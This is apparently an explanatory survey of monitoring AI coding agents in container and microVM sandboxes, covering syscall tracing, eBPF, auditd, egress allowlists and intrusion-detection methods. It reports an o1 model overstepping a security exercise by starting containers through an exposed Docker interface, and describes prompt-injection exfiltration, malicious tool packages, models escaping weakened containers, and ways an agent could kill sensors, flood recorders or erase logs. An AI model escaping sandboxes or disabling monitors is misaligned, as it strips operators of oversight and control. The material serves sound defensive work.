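# Host-based and network-based monitoring of AI agents in sandboxes

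## AI agents, container sandboxes and the places they can be watched

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can change files, start programs and open network connections as well as produce text. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read a repository, edit it, install packages and run tests. Because an agent chooses its commands as it works, operators usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and machines it can reach.

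Two kinds of monitoring apply to such a sandbox. Host-based monitoring records activity on the machine where the agent's tools run, including which programs start, which files they open and which connections they request. Network-based monitoring records traffic entering or leaving sandboxes, or passing between them. Security teams used both to find intruders on ordinary servers long before agents existed, but the methods are less well suited to agents. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intruder has to break in before running any commands, whereas an agent's operator gives it that ability at the start.

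### From a tool call to a packet

Code outside the model carries out all of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer lists the available tools, the model emits a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and other code performs the operation and returns the result as text. Engineers call this code the harness and each request a tool call.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a tool call through Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and then:

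1. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's message, the list of tools and a description of the sandbox.
2. The model returns a request for the tool `shell`, with the command `cat README.md` and a working directory.
3. The harness starts a process that runs the command.
4. The harness appends the command's output to the prompt and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

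Most of what a monitor could record happens in step 3. To open a file, start a program or make a connection, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. For `cat README.md`, a process typically copies itself (`fork` or `clone`), the copy loads the program `cat` (`execve`), and `cat` opens the file (`openat`), reads it and writes the contents to its output. This sends no packets. If the command had been `curl`, which transfers data over the network, the process would also have called `connect`, and the kernel would have turned its data into packets. Step 4 does produce traffic when the model runs on a provider's servers, because the next query contains the README's text. A coding agent that uses such a model therefore routinely sends file contents to an outside company.

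Sensors can be placed at three points on this path. At the application, the harness can log the prompts, messages, tool descriptions and tool calls. This is the only log that includes the stated reasons for a command, but it doesn't show everything the command did. For `python build.py`, it contains that line and whatever the script printed, but not which files the script opened. On the host, a sensor can record the system calls of every process, including programs that the script started without the harness. On the network, a sensor can record the destinations, times and sizes of traffic, as well as the contents where encryption does not hide them.

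*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between an agent's intent and its system calls. In its example, an agent asked to tidy up some code reads a web page with a hidden instruction while searching for documentation, and inserts a backdoor. The application log shows a successful "execute script" call, and the host log shows a `bash` process writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither looks alarming. *AgentSight* also calls system-level events without the model's instructions "meaningless noise". That is too strong, since the detectors in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did clearly better than chance using system calls alone.

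Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and a code-execution tool, on its own servers, so a sensor in the developer's sandbox records none of their effects. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, further complicates monitoring because some MCP servers are packages that run beside the agent and others are remote services. An MCP server answers the request `tools/list` with the name, description and input format of each tool it offers, and runs a tool when it receives `tools/call`. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024, OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and by mid-2026 a public directory listed more than 20,000 third-party servers, according to King and colleagues.

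Bolin notes that Codex's own sandbox covers only its shell tool, and that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic to the MCP connectors that a user enables travels through Anthropic's servers rather than the session's network, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. A network monitor at the sandbox's edge can therefore miss traffic that the agent causes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) prefers NemoClaw's approach of launching the whole agent inside a sandbox, since this leaves fewer helper tools running outside it.

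### Containers and small virtual machines

Much of the open-source agent ecosystem uses containers, most often Docker's. A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes whose view of the machine the kernel restricts, mostly through namespaces. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a global resource that makes the resource look like a private copy to the processes inside. Of the eight types, a network namespace gives processes their own network devices and ports, a process-ID namespace stops them from listing the host's other processes, and others cover mounted file systems, user IDs and host names. Control groups (cgroups) cap the processor time and memory the container can use, and a seccomp filter limits which system calls its processes can make.

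All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so one sensor in that kernel can record every container's system calls. Sharing also weakens security, because any container can reach a bug in the kernel. Operators can block more system calls to reduce this risk, but programs then break. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 224 system calls that a typical Ubuntu installation needs to run without problems.

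A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the workload its own kernel. The untrusted code calls this guest kernel. The processor's virtualization features and a small program on the host restrict what the guest kernel can reach. Virtual machines used to start slowly and use a lot of memory. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, boots to application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead per machine.

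Moving from containers to microVMs also changes where a host sensor has to run. Each Firecracker microVM runs as one process on the host, so a sensor there records the machine's disk and network activity as a whole, but not which program, such as `cat` or `curl`, caused it. Recording individual programs requires a sensor inside the guest, where an agent that takes over the guest kernel could tamper with it. Anthropic gives each Claude Code cloud session a fresh virtual machine, while OpenAI runs Codex's cloud tasks in containers that it manages.

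Marchand and colleagues tested plain containers by building 18 with known weaknesses, such as an exposed Docker control interface or an unpatched kernel bug. They gave models a shell in each and told them to read a file on the host. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a token budget forty times larger and solved every task at least once in five tries. Because the researchers planted the weaknesses, these figures apply only to badly configured or unpatched containers. The results still fit the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Marchand and colleagues cite, that a virtual machine should be the minimum, with the container inside it.

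The experiment had no intrusion detection and gave the models no reason to avoid detection. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, usually because the agent's exploit had crashed it. In a real deployment, such a crash would attract attention.

### Why sandboxes allow some egress, and what that leaves to monitoring

Most agents would stop working if an operator cut their sandbox off from the network entirely. Docker warns that a policy allowing only package repositories would block a coding agent's connection to its own model. The agent usually also has to download the libraries that a project depends on. Operators therefore permit some egress (traffic going out of the sandbox), typically through an allowlist of destinations. The "Balanced" preset in Docker's agent sandboxes denies everything except a baseline list that includes AI providers, package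 managers, code hosts and cloud services. The default in Claude Code's cloud sessions is similar, and even the strictest level, "None", leaves the connection to Anthropic's model open.

OpenAI sets internet access by phase. A setup script runs first, with full internet access, and installs what the task needs. OpenAI then removes any secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Users who enable access can restrict it to listed domains and to request types that normally only fetch data.

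Data could leave the sandbox through any permitted destination. Docker's *Policies* cautions that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's permits access to anything there, including content from strangers. Anyone can open a GitHub account, including an attacker. The destination is the same whether a connection to GitHub fetches a library or uploads a stolen key.

Containment limits what an agent can do, whereas monitoring records what it does and judges the record. *Airlock* (2026) describes a strict form of containment in OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for agents. A small process in the sandbox traps every request for a network connection and forwards it to a supervisor outside, which checks it against a policy and, if the policy permits, opens the real connection itself. An outer barrier blocks every other network path. This setup stops forbidden connections even when nobody is monitoring the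 agent, but it allows permitted ones whatever their purpose, so judging the purpose requires monitoring. The same component often supports both containment and monitoring. Docker's tool, for example, has one command that adds a rule and another that lists the hosts each sandbox has contacted.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that containment has to restrict both file and network access. A compromised agent could send out the user's login keys if there were no network limits, and could alter the system around it to gain network access if there were no file limits. The argument is sound, but Anthropic's conclusion that even a successful attack on the agent is "fully isolated" holds only for what lies outside the sandbox. The project is inside it, so a compromised agent can still put a flaw into the code, or upload the code if the allowlist includes a suitable host.

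### Misuse, compromise and overstepping

A monitor may have to catch three quite different things.

One case is misuse, in which the user is the attacker. King and colleagues include sessions in which the user's prompt asks for a harmful action disguised as a harmless task. For example, a user might request a "backup of the configuration" that has the agent copy a password file to an outside server. The agent follows its instructions, and the request appears in the application log.

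Compromise comes from an outsider, and its best-known form is prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a README file. Since the harness puts whatever the agent reads into the same prompt as the user's request, the model may follow the attacker's text as if it were part of the job. In OpenAI's example, a bug report contains instructions to run a short script that posts the latest commit, the most recent recorded change to the code, to a stranger's server. Zheng and colleagues staged a similar attack by telling an agent to download and build a program whose README pointed to a page with a hidden prompt. The agent read `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts, and sent it to a collection server with a command disguised as a build step.

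An outsider can also tamper with a tool package, without having to fool the model. In a scenario from King and colleagues, an MCP package does the job it advertises but also reads a credentials file, copies it to a hidden temporary file and posts it to the attacker. The user receives the legitimate work they asked for and the transcript contains an ordinary tool call, so the theft is visible only in the host and network records.

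The remaining case is an agent that exceeds its task without an attacker or user prompting it to. Marchand and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI reported in 2024 involving its o1 model. The model had to retrieve a hidden string in a security exercise. It scanned the network, found a misconfigured Docker control interface on the machine hosting the test, and used it to start containers and read protected files.

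King and colleagues define their attacks by three kinds of attacker: one who tampers with a package, one who plants content, and a malicious user. An overstepping agent fits none of these, so detection rates from their sessions apply to it only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable in one respect, because a network scan or a read of a credentials file produces much the same system calls regardless of who intended it. One host sensor can therefore cover all three threats, but it can't tell them apart by those calls.

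### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each session a suspicion score, and an operator picks the threshold above which a session is flagged. A session here is one run of an agent on one task, which King and colleagues measure from the start of the container to its removal. Suppose a detector scores nine sessions. Four were attacks, which scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five were harmless, which scored 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

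With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four attacks, so its true-positive rate is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every attack but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%. Both rates depend on the threshold the operator chooses as well as on the detector.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes that dependence. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless session. With attack scores $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and harmless scores $h_1,\dots,h_n$,

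$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } a_i > h_j}{mn},$$

where a tie counts as half a pair. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The attacks at 0.9 and 0.8 each beat all five harmless sessions, the one at 0.6 beats four, and the one at 0.3 beats three. That makes 17 of 20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. King and colleagues treat 0.75 as the lowest acceptable value.

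Because attacks are rare, a detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. In 1,000 sessions containing four attacks, the same detector at the 0.5 threshold would catch three of the attacks but also flag about 199 of the 996 harmless sessions. Roughly one in every 67 alarms would be an attack.

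## How system calls are traced in a container sandbox

Linux offers several ways to record system calls. They differ in how much they slow the program, whether they can stop a call, and what happens when calls come faster than the recorder can process them. The records themselves look much alike. Suppose an agent runs `python build.py`, and the script reads a file of secrets and posts it to an outside server. A system-call log would include lines like these (simplified):

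```
41  0.000  execve("/usr/bin/python", ["python", "build.py"], ...) = 0
41  0.062  openat(AT_FDCWD, ".env", O_RDONLY) = 3
41  0.063  read(3, "DB_PASSWORD=...", 4096) = 118
41  0.071  connect(4, {AF_INET, "198.51.100.7":80}, 16) = 0
41  0.072  sendto(4, "POST /u HTTP/1.1 ...", 301, 0) = 301
```

Each line gives a process number, a time in seconds, the call with its arguments and, after the equals sign, the value the kernel returned.

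- `execve` loads Python into process 41. Its arguments contain the command line, which an analyst can match with the agent's tool call.
- `openat` opens `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords. `AT_FDCWD` means that the path starts from the current directory. The returned 3 is a file descriptor, the number the process uses for this open file from then on.
- `read` copies 118 bytes from descriptor 3 into the process's memory. The line doesn't contain the file's name.
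- `connect` links descriptor 4, a socket that the process created earlier, to port 80 at an outside address.
- `sendto` hands the kernel 301 bytes to transmit.

The sequence is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the 118 bytes are among the 301. The connection is unencrypted, so the text of the message could show whether they are. With HTTPS, the process encrypts the data before it calls the kernel, so the log would contain only encrypted bytes, and an analyst would have to rely on the order and size of the calls.

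### ptrace and strace

`strace` is a debugging tool that logs a program's system calls. It runs as an ordinary process beside the program and relies on `ptrace`, a system call that lets one process control another. The kernel pauses the traced process whenever it enters a system call and wakes `strace`, which reads the arguments and lets the process continue. The same happens when the call returns. A tool built on `ptrace` can also change or block a call while the process is paused, although `strace` normally only records calls.

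The pauses make `strace` slow. In a worst-case test, *strace wow much syscall* (2014) used the program `dd` to copy 512,000 bytes one at a time. The copy took 0.10 seconds without `strace` and 46 seconds with it, 442 times as long. `strace` was set to report only `accept`, which `dd` never calls, but by default it still stops the process at every call. Since `dd` makes a read and a write for each byte, the delay was about 45 microseconds per call. Findlay, in *Security Applications of Extended BPF Under the Linux Kernel*, puts the typical slowdown at 10 to 100 times and rules out `ptrace` for security monitoring in production.

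That verdict applies better to a busy server than to an agent, which spends much of its time waiting for the model. King and colleagues used `strace` to record 15 kinds of call, with about 3,500 events in an average session. At 45 microseconds each, those events would add about 0.16 seconds. The true delay is higher because `strace` also stops at calls it doesn't record, but even ten times as many stops would add less than two seconds to a session that may last three minutes. `strace` would slow a large software build inside the sandbox much more.

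Since version 5.3, `strace` has had a `--seccomp-bpf` option that stops the traced process only at the chosen calls. The FOSDEM talk *strace --seccomp-bpf* presents it as a solution for users who want to trace only a few calls. *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* (2019) tested it on a Linux kernel build, tracing `connect` calls. The build ran about twice as fast as under ordinary `strace`, and only slightly slower than with no tracing. The option would help King and colleagues less, because their 15 calls include `read`, `write` and `openat`, which are among the most common.

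### The Linux audit system

The kernel has its own audit system, which records system calls that match a list of rules but doesn't block them. An operator might load one rule that matches every `execve` call and another that matches every `openat` call on a certain path. When a call matches, the kernel puts a record in a buffer, and a background program on the host, usually `auditd`, writes it to a log.

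How much `auditd` slows a system depends almost entirely on its rules. *Ellipsis* (2022) timed `getpid`, a call that does very little. Auditing the call added up to just under 100 microseconds, while rules that left it out added 1 microsecond or less. This explains why published overheads for `auditd` differ so widely. *APTSHIELD* (2021) found that turning it on lowered a machine's score on UnixBench, a general performance test, by about 0.3%. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich configured `auditd` to record 80 kinds of call, including every read and write. This slowed a script that repeatedly starts a tiny program by a factor of about 5, and Postmark, a benchmark that imitates a mail server, by a factor of 8. Three minutes of Postmark produced 26 gigabytes of log.

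Steve Grubb of Red Hat told a developer in *overhead of auditd* (2019) that audit works fine for intrusion detection, but that recording every call of every program "will kill your system". For an agent's sandbox, a reasonable compromise would be to record `execve`, `connect` and attempts to open sensitive files. Those rules would capture three of the five lines in the example but miss `read` and `sendto`, so the log would not show how much data the script read and sent.

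### eBPF programs

eBPF is a Linux facility that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel runs such a program each time execution reaches a chosen point, or hook. Before loading it, a part of the kernel called the verifier checks that the program will finish and won't touch memory it shouldn't. As of 2020, according to Findlay, it rejected unbounded loops, memory accesses without a bounds check and programs longer than a million instructions. Kernel modules, an older way of adding code to the kernel, go through no such check, and a bug in one can crash the machine.

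The eBPF verifier has had bugs, and one of the escape tasks that Marchand and colleagues built uses a 2017 flaw in it to gain control of the kernel. An operator can use eBPF to watch a sandbox, but shouldn't let the agent load eBPF programs.

Monitors usually record system calls through tracepoints, which are hooks that the kernel's developers placed at the entry and exit of every call. An eBPF program at the entry reads the arguments, and one at the exit reads the return value. These programs can't deny a call, but programs on security hooks can, because those hooks sit where the kernel decides whether to permit an operation such as opening a file. Sekar and colleagues avoided security hooks because some distributions, including Ubuntu, required a rebuilt kernel before eBPF programs could use them.

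An eBPF program normally copies its record into a ring buffer, an area of memory that a monitoring program reads. The traced process doesn't wait for the reader, which saves time, but if the reader falls behind, the buffer fills and the kernel discards records. On the Postmark benchmark, two eBPF tools, Tracee and Tetragon, lost about 90% of the records, and Sysdig, another widely used recorder, lost about 60%. Sekar and colleagues concede that Tracee and Tetragon may not have been designed to log everything.

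Their own logger, eAudit, avoids the losses by sending records in batches. Let $t_q$ be the time it takes to put one message on the ring buffer and $t_s$ the time it takes to wake the reader. If each message holds $p$ records and the logger wakes the reader once every $w$ messages, buffering costs

$$O = \frac{t_q + t_s/w}{p}$$

per record. On a machine with $N$ processors, the number of records waiting in memory can reach

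$$L = (N + w)\,p.$$

Bigger batches reduce the processing time per record, but they leave more records in memory, where an intruder could erase them. The product $O \cdot L$ doesn't depend on $p$ and is smallest when $w = \sqrt{N t_s / t_q}$. On a 12-processor machine, $t_q$ was about 0.8 microseconds and $t_s$ about 2.9, so the best $w$ is between 6 and 7. Sekar and colleagues chose 8, because the curve is nearly flat there, and set $p$ to 100. The time per record fell from 3.7 microseconds without batching to about 0.01, but up to 2,000 records could be waiting in memory.

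With these settings, eAudit lost nothing in any benchmark, even at 17 million calls a second. On Postmark and the program-starting script, it used between 4% and 5% as much processor time as the benchmark itself. It increased elapsed time by an average of 18% across all seven benchmarks, or 5.8% excluding the three designed to make calls as fast as the machine can.

Few agent sessions come near such rates. The average session from King and colleagues has 3,500 events, which would hardly strain any of these tools. An agent could still overwhelm a recorder on purpose, since a short program that reads and writes in a loop produced the 17 million calls a second. That many calls would slow the agent down under `strace` and leave gaps in the log with many eBPF tools.

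*eBPF-PATROL* (Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that both records and blocks system calls. Its eBPF programs watch a few calls, including `execve`, `open`, `ptrace` and `mount`, and a controller outside the kernel compares each event with the operator's rules. One sample rule denies containers any access to `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds password hashes. A seccomp filter can't enforce that rule because it can't read the file path passed to a call. The tool reduced throughput by 2.1% for the Redis database and 2.5% for the NGINX web server.

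It also stopped all four kinds of attack in the test, with one false alarm, caused by a harmless diagnostic script that used `ptrace`. But the test is small, and the rules suit servers rather than agents. One rule blocks `bash`, `nc` and `python` from starting, to stop an intruder from opening a remote shell, but in a coding agent's sandbox it would also disable the agent.

On average, the tool reached a decision 23 microseconds after intercepting a call. The kernel does not wait while the controller evaluates rules, so the call may finish before the decision is made. To stop the first forbidden call reliably, the rule must already be in the kernel, ideally on a security hook.

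### File-event notification

The Linux interfaces `inotify` and `fanotify` report file activity instead of system calls. A monitor, which can run on the host or in the container, gives the kernel a list of files or directories to watch. The kernel then reports when a process opens, changes or deletes one of them. In the example, a watch on `.env` would report that a process had opened and read the file, but not the connection that followed. Unlike `inotify`, `fanotify` identifies the process, and it can also pause an attempt to open a file until the monitor allows or denies it.

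The developer Grubb was answering had suggested `inotify` as a lighter basis for intrusion detection. The suggestion is plausible because the kernel does extra work only when a process touches a watched file, no matter how many other system calls the machine makes.

File events are especially relevant to agents that keep files of notes and instructions between sessions. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, study attacks in which a compromised agent alters such a file and so changes its own later behaviour. They record the path, the kind of change, the difference in size and permissions, and the time since the last similar event. They combine `inotify` and `fanotify` with `auditd`, eBPF and Sysdig to identify which process made each change and what started that process. The records omit the file's text, so a harmful new line can look the same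 as a useful one of the same length.

### Tying events to one session

An analyst can't reliably judge a session from a log without knowing which events belong to it. King and colleagues therefore give each session its own container and its own `strace`, attached to the agent's first process. With the option `-f`, `strace` also follows all of that process's descendants. The container has its own process-ID namespace, so no process outside it can be a descendant. Each `strace` writes to a separate log, so events from different sessions don't mix.

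To test whether logged events were assigned to the right session, researchers ran three sessions at once, ten times, for a total of 30 sessions. Each session ran a script that put a unique tag into its command lines, file paths and written data. The logs contained 8,240 events from 450 processes, and none carried another session's tag. Only 720 lines carried any tag, so the tags directly test only part of the log. The rest of the evidence comes from the design and from a separate monitor on the host, which looked up each process's control group 20 times a second and found every process in the right container.

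The method doesn't cover agents that run directly on a shared machine without a wrapper, agents that were already running when the sensor started, or agents built into a code editor or desktop application.

A sensor on the host receives events from all containers in one stream and has to identify which container each event came from. Container software normally puts each container in its own control group (cgroup), and an eBPF program can read the caller's cgroup ID when the call is made. eBPF-PATROL attaches this ID and the namespace IDs to every event, so the operator needs only a table of which cgroup belongs to which session. Process IDs alone are not enough, because a process in a container has a different ID on the host, and the kernel reuses IDs.

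Tracing system calls by parent process or by cgroup misses work that the agent delegates to a program outside its container. When the o1 model started new containers through Docker's control interface, Docker's background service would have been their parent, and each would normally have had a new cgroup. A log of the original session would contain the connection to Docker but none of the commands run in the new containers.

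Analysts also have to match events to files. In the example, they can identify the file in `read(3, ...)` only from the earlier line in which `openat` returned 3. A program can close descriptor 3 and receive the same number for another file or a socket, or it can duplicate a descriptor under a new number. The 15 calls that King and colleagues record do not include `close` or `dup`, which duplicates a descriptor, so their logs can leave it unclear what a descriptor refers to. The 80 calls used for eAudit include both.

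*Diagnosing applications' I/O behavior through system call observability* (Esteves, Macedo and colleagues, 2023) describes DIO, an eBPF tool that uses data from the kernel to identify the file involved in each event. DIO labels the event with the disk's number, the file's inode number (its identifier on that disk) and the time the file was first accessed, and later matches these labels to file paths.

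The time is necessary because file systems reuse inode numbers. Esteves and colleagues used DIO to examine Fluent Bit, a program that forwards log files. When another program deleted `app.log` and created a new file with the same name, the new file received the old inode number, 12. Fluent Bit treated it as the old file, began reading at byte 26 and lost the 16 bytes that the new file contained. A monitor that identified files only by name and inode number would also treat the two files as one.

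Looking up this information takes time. In tests with the database RocksDB, the workload took 1.71 times as long under `strace` as without tracing, 1.37 times as long under DIO, and 1.04 times as long under Sysdig. But Sysdig failed to supply a path for 45% of the events.

### Sandboxes with their own kernel

All of this assumes that the agent's processes call the host's kernel directly. In gVisor, a sandbox originally developed at Google, their system calls go to the Sentry, a program that sits between the container and the host and acts as their kernel. As gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) describes, when a program in the sandbox makes a system call, a small handler writes the request into shared memory, and the Sentry carries it out.

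The Sentry needs the host's kernel for some of its own work. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, explains that a seccomp filter limits which calls gVisor itself can make. A sensor on the host therefore records gVisor's calls, not those of the programs inside the sandbox. Some of gVisor's calls may result from the script reading `.env` and connecting to a server, but the sensor's log would not show `python` opening the file. To record that, the operator needs a feed of events from the Sentry, which gVisor can provide.

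A host sensor can't trace individual programs in a microVM either, but the usual tools work if the operator installs them in the guest. Ghimire and colleagues list including eBPF-PATROL in the virtual machine's image as one way to deploy it.

According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest providers of hosted models typically use microVMs or gVisor. The loss of detail is therefore mainly a problem for hosted services. A developer who runs an agent in Docker on a laptop can still record everything from the host.

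### Who could tamper with the sensor

A misbehaving agent, or one that an attacker controls, may try to stop the recording or alter the log. How hard this is depends mostly on where the sensor runs.

| Where the sensor runs | What it can record | What an agent needs in order to tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the container | System calls of the container's processes | The sensor's user account, or root in the container |
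| Host kernel, with an ordinary container | System calls of the container's processes | An escape from the container and root on the host |
| Inside a microVM's guest | System calls of the guest's processes | Root in the guest |
| gVisor's Sentry | System calls that the Sentry handles | Control of the Sentry |
| Host, outside a guest kernel | The sandbox's own requests to the host | An escape from the sandbox and root on the host |
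| Log server on another machine | Whatever the sensor has sent | A separate break-in to change old records; control of the sensor to falsify new ones |

The sensor used by King and colleagues is the most exposed to tampering. Their containers need permission to use `ptrace`, which an agent could use to interfere with `strace`. The attempt would appear in the log, because `ptrace` is one of the 15 recorded calls, but their detectors ignore it. An agent could also kill `strace`, and because the `kill` call isn't recorded, the log might end without showing why. This is acceptable for an experiment with staged attacks, but an operator who expects a hostile agent needs a sensor that is harder to disable.

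Running the monitor under a separate user account helps protect it, provided the agent doesn't have root. Chen and colleagues assume that their monitors and backups run under an account that the agent can't write to. But many sandboxes give the agent root. Root in an ordinary container doesn't normally give the agent control over an eBPF program in the host's kernel, whereas root in a microVM's guest is enough to switch off a sensor there. Moving an agent from a container to a microVM therefore protects the host better but may leave the detailed sensor more exposed. gVisor partly avoids this trade-off, because the agent has to break into the Sentry before it can interfere with the Sentry's feed.

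A sensor on the host isn't entirely out of an agent's reach either. An agent that escapes its container and gains root on the host could stop the sensor and delete its logs. On SandboxEscapeBench, a set of deliberately weakened containers built by Marchand and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 escaped in about two-thirds of their attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in about five out of six.

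Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* describes how the company sends audit records off each machine immediately. Those copies would survive if an intruder took over the machine, but any records still in memory would be at risk. Sekar and colleagues counted such records by killing a benchmark at a random moment and measuring how much the log grew afterwards. `auditd` had about 80,000 records waiting and Sysdig had more than 50,000. Each backlog held roughly a second of activity, which is enough time for an automated attack to erase the evidence of its own entry.

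eAudit reduced the number to about 430 on average in single-processor tests. Earlier research had found that a few hundred calls can be enough for an attacker to gain control and tamper with the log, so eAudit also ranks calls by importance. It forwards `execve`, `setuid`, `kill` and `ptrace` at once, and lets ordinary reads and writes wait up to 16 milliseconds. Fewer than four of the most important records, on average, were then still in memory at any moment.

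## How host intrusion detection turns traces into alerts

A detector turns a trace into an alert by comparing the trace with a description of what should or shouldn't happen. Misuse detection describes known attacks, for example by the name of a hacking tool. Anomaly detection describes harmless activity and flags whatever departs from it. This can catch new attacks, but it produces a false alarm whenever harmless activity is missing from the description.

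Host detectors fall roughly into five families:

| Family | Input | What raises an alert | Assumption about harmless activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-integrity checking | Two snapshots of chosen files | A difference between the snapshots | The chosen files rarely change |
| Runtime rules | System-call events, one at a time | An event that meets a written condition | The operator can say in advance which events are suspicious |
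| Call-sequence models | The order of a program's system calls | Short sequences absent from earlier runs | A program keeps repeating the same short sequences |
| Provenance-graph models | Links between processes, files and network addresses | Links or whole graphs unlike earlier ones | Data normally flows along familiar paths |
| Learned classifiers | Measurements of events, or the log's text | A score above a threshold, or a model's verdict | The examples or background knowledge cover normal work |

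### File-integrity checking

AIDE (Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment) checks whether files have changed. An administrator lists the files to watch and runs `aide --init` on a clean machine. AIDE then stores each file's permissions, owner, size, dates and other attributes. It also stores a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if any byte changes. A later `aide --check` repeats the measurements and reports every file that has been added, removed or changed.

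The hash is needed because an intruder can forge a file's size and dates. *The AIDE manual* (Lehti, Haber and colleagues) gives the example of an intruder who replaces `ls`, the program that lists files, with a version that hides the intruder's own files. An administrator using `ls` would not see those files, but AIDE would report that `ls` had changed. An intruder with enough access could also alter AIDE, so the manual recommends keeping AIDE and its database on read-only media.

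The method works only if the watched files normally stay the same. The manual therefore advises administrators to leave out logs, temporary directories, users' home directories and anything else that changes regularly. Even then, small changes pile up until the report becomes unreadable, and the administrator has to approve a new baseline by hand.

A sandbox simplifies the first step because every session can start from the same container image, which serves as the baseline. But a coding agent does most of its work in a project directory, where files are supposed to change. AIDE is more useful for files the agent has no reason to alter, such as the sandbox's security settings. It is a poor defence against theft because reading a file doesn't change its contents or hash.

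### Runtime rules

Falco, an open-source monitor for hosts and containers, tests events against rules as they arrive. This rule, slightly shortened from its documentation, detects a shell that starts in a container:

```
- rule: shell_in_container
  condition: spawned_process and container and proc.name = bash
  output: shell in a container (parent=%proc.pname cmdline=%proc.cmdline)
  priority: WARNING
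```

- `rule` gives the rule a name.
- `condition` is a true-or-false test with three parts. `spawned_process` is a macro, a named condition that several rules can share. It stands for `evt.type = execve and evt.dir = <`, which matches an `execve` call at the moment it returns. `container` is another macro and stands for `container.id != host`, which excludes processes that run directly on the host. `proc.name = bash` requires the new program to be the shell `bash`.
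- `output` is the text of the alert. Falco fills in the fields that start with a percent sign, here the name of the parent process and the full command line.
- `priority` sets how serious the alert is.

A rule that alerts whenever a shell starts makes sense in a container that runs only a web server. Nobody should need a shell there, so a new `bash` process may well belong to an intruder. In a coding agent's sandbox, the same rule could fire at every shell command.

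Falco's *Default Rules* contains other rules based on the same assumption that a running container doesn't change. One flags any package manager that starts in a container, and its description recommends deploying a new container instead of modifying the old one. Another flags download tools such as `curl` and `wget`. Operators can list known exceptions to the package manager rule, but if they exempt an agent's sandbox, the rule will also ignore a package that an attacker persuaded the agent to install.

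Narrower rules avoid some of this difficulty. One default rule flags network tools that start while npm, the JavaScript package manager, is installing something. It checks the new process's ancestors, so it would match an install script that runs the network scanner `nmap` but not an agent that runs `nmap` directly. This suits an agent better than a general ban because agents often have reason to install packages, and installation rarely requires a network scan.

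Each condition applies to a single event and the process that caused it. A rule can flag a program that opens `.env`, or one that connects to an unlisted address, but it can't detect that the same process did one and then the other.

### Sequences of system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues proposed describing a program's normal behaviour by the order of its system calls. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones. To keep the method simple, they ignored the calls' arguments and timing.

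Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, refined the method. They slide a window of fixed length along a normal trace, one call at a time, and store every different sequence they find. Suppose the window covers three calls and the normal trace is:

```
open, read, write, close, open, read, write, close
```

The trace has six windows, but the last two repeat the first two. The database therefore contains four sequences: `open, read, write`; `read, write, close`; `write, close, open`; and `close, open, read`. Now the program produces a new trace with a `connect` in it:

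```
open, read, write, close, open, read, connect, write, close
```

| Window | Calls | In the database? | Differences from the closest stored sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, write | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | read, write, close | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | write, close, open | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | close, open, read | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | open, read, connect | No | 1 |
| 6 | read, connect, write | No | 2 |
| 7 | connect, write, close | No | 1 |

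Three of the seven windows (43%) are unseen. A single extra call causes three mismatches because the windows overlap, so mismatches tend to come in bursts.

The percentage is a poor measure for a server that runs for weeks, because a short attack would barely change it. Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred to use the last column of the table. They divided the largest number of differences found anywhere in the trace by the window length. The result here is 2/3, and a longer trace would not lower it.

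Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, call the method STIDE, for sequence time-delay embedding. They instead count the mismatches among the most recent 20 windows and raise an alarm when the count reaches a threshold, which they varied from 1 to 20. The example would raise an alarm only if the threshold were 3 or lower.

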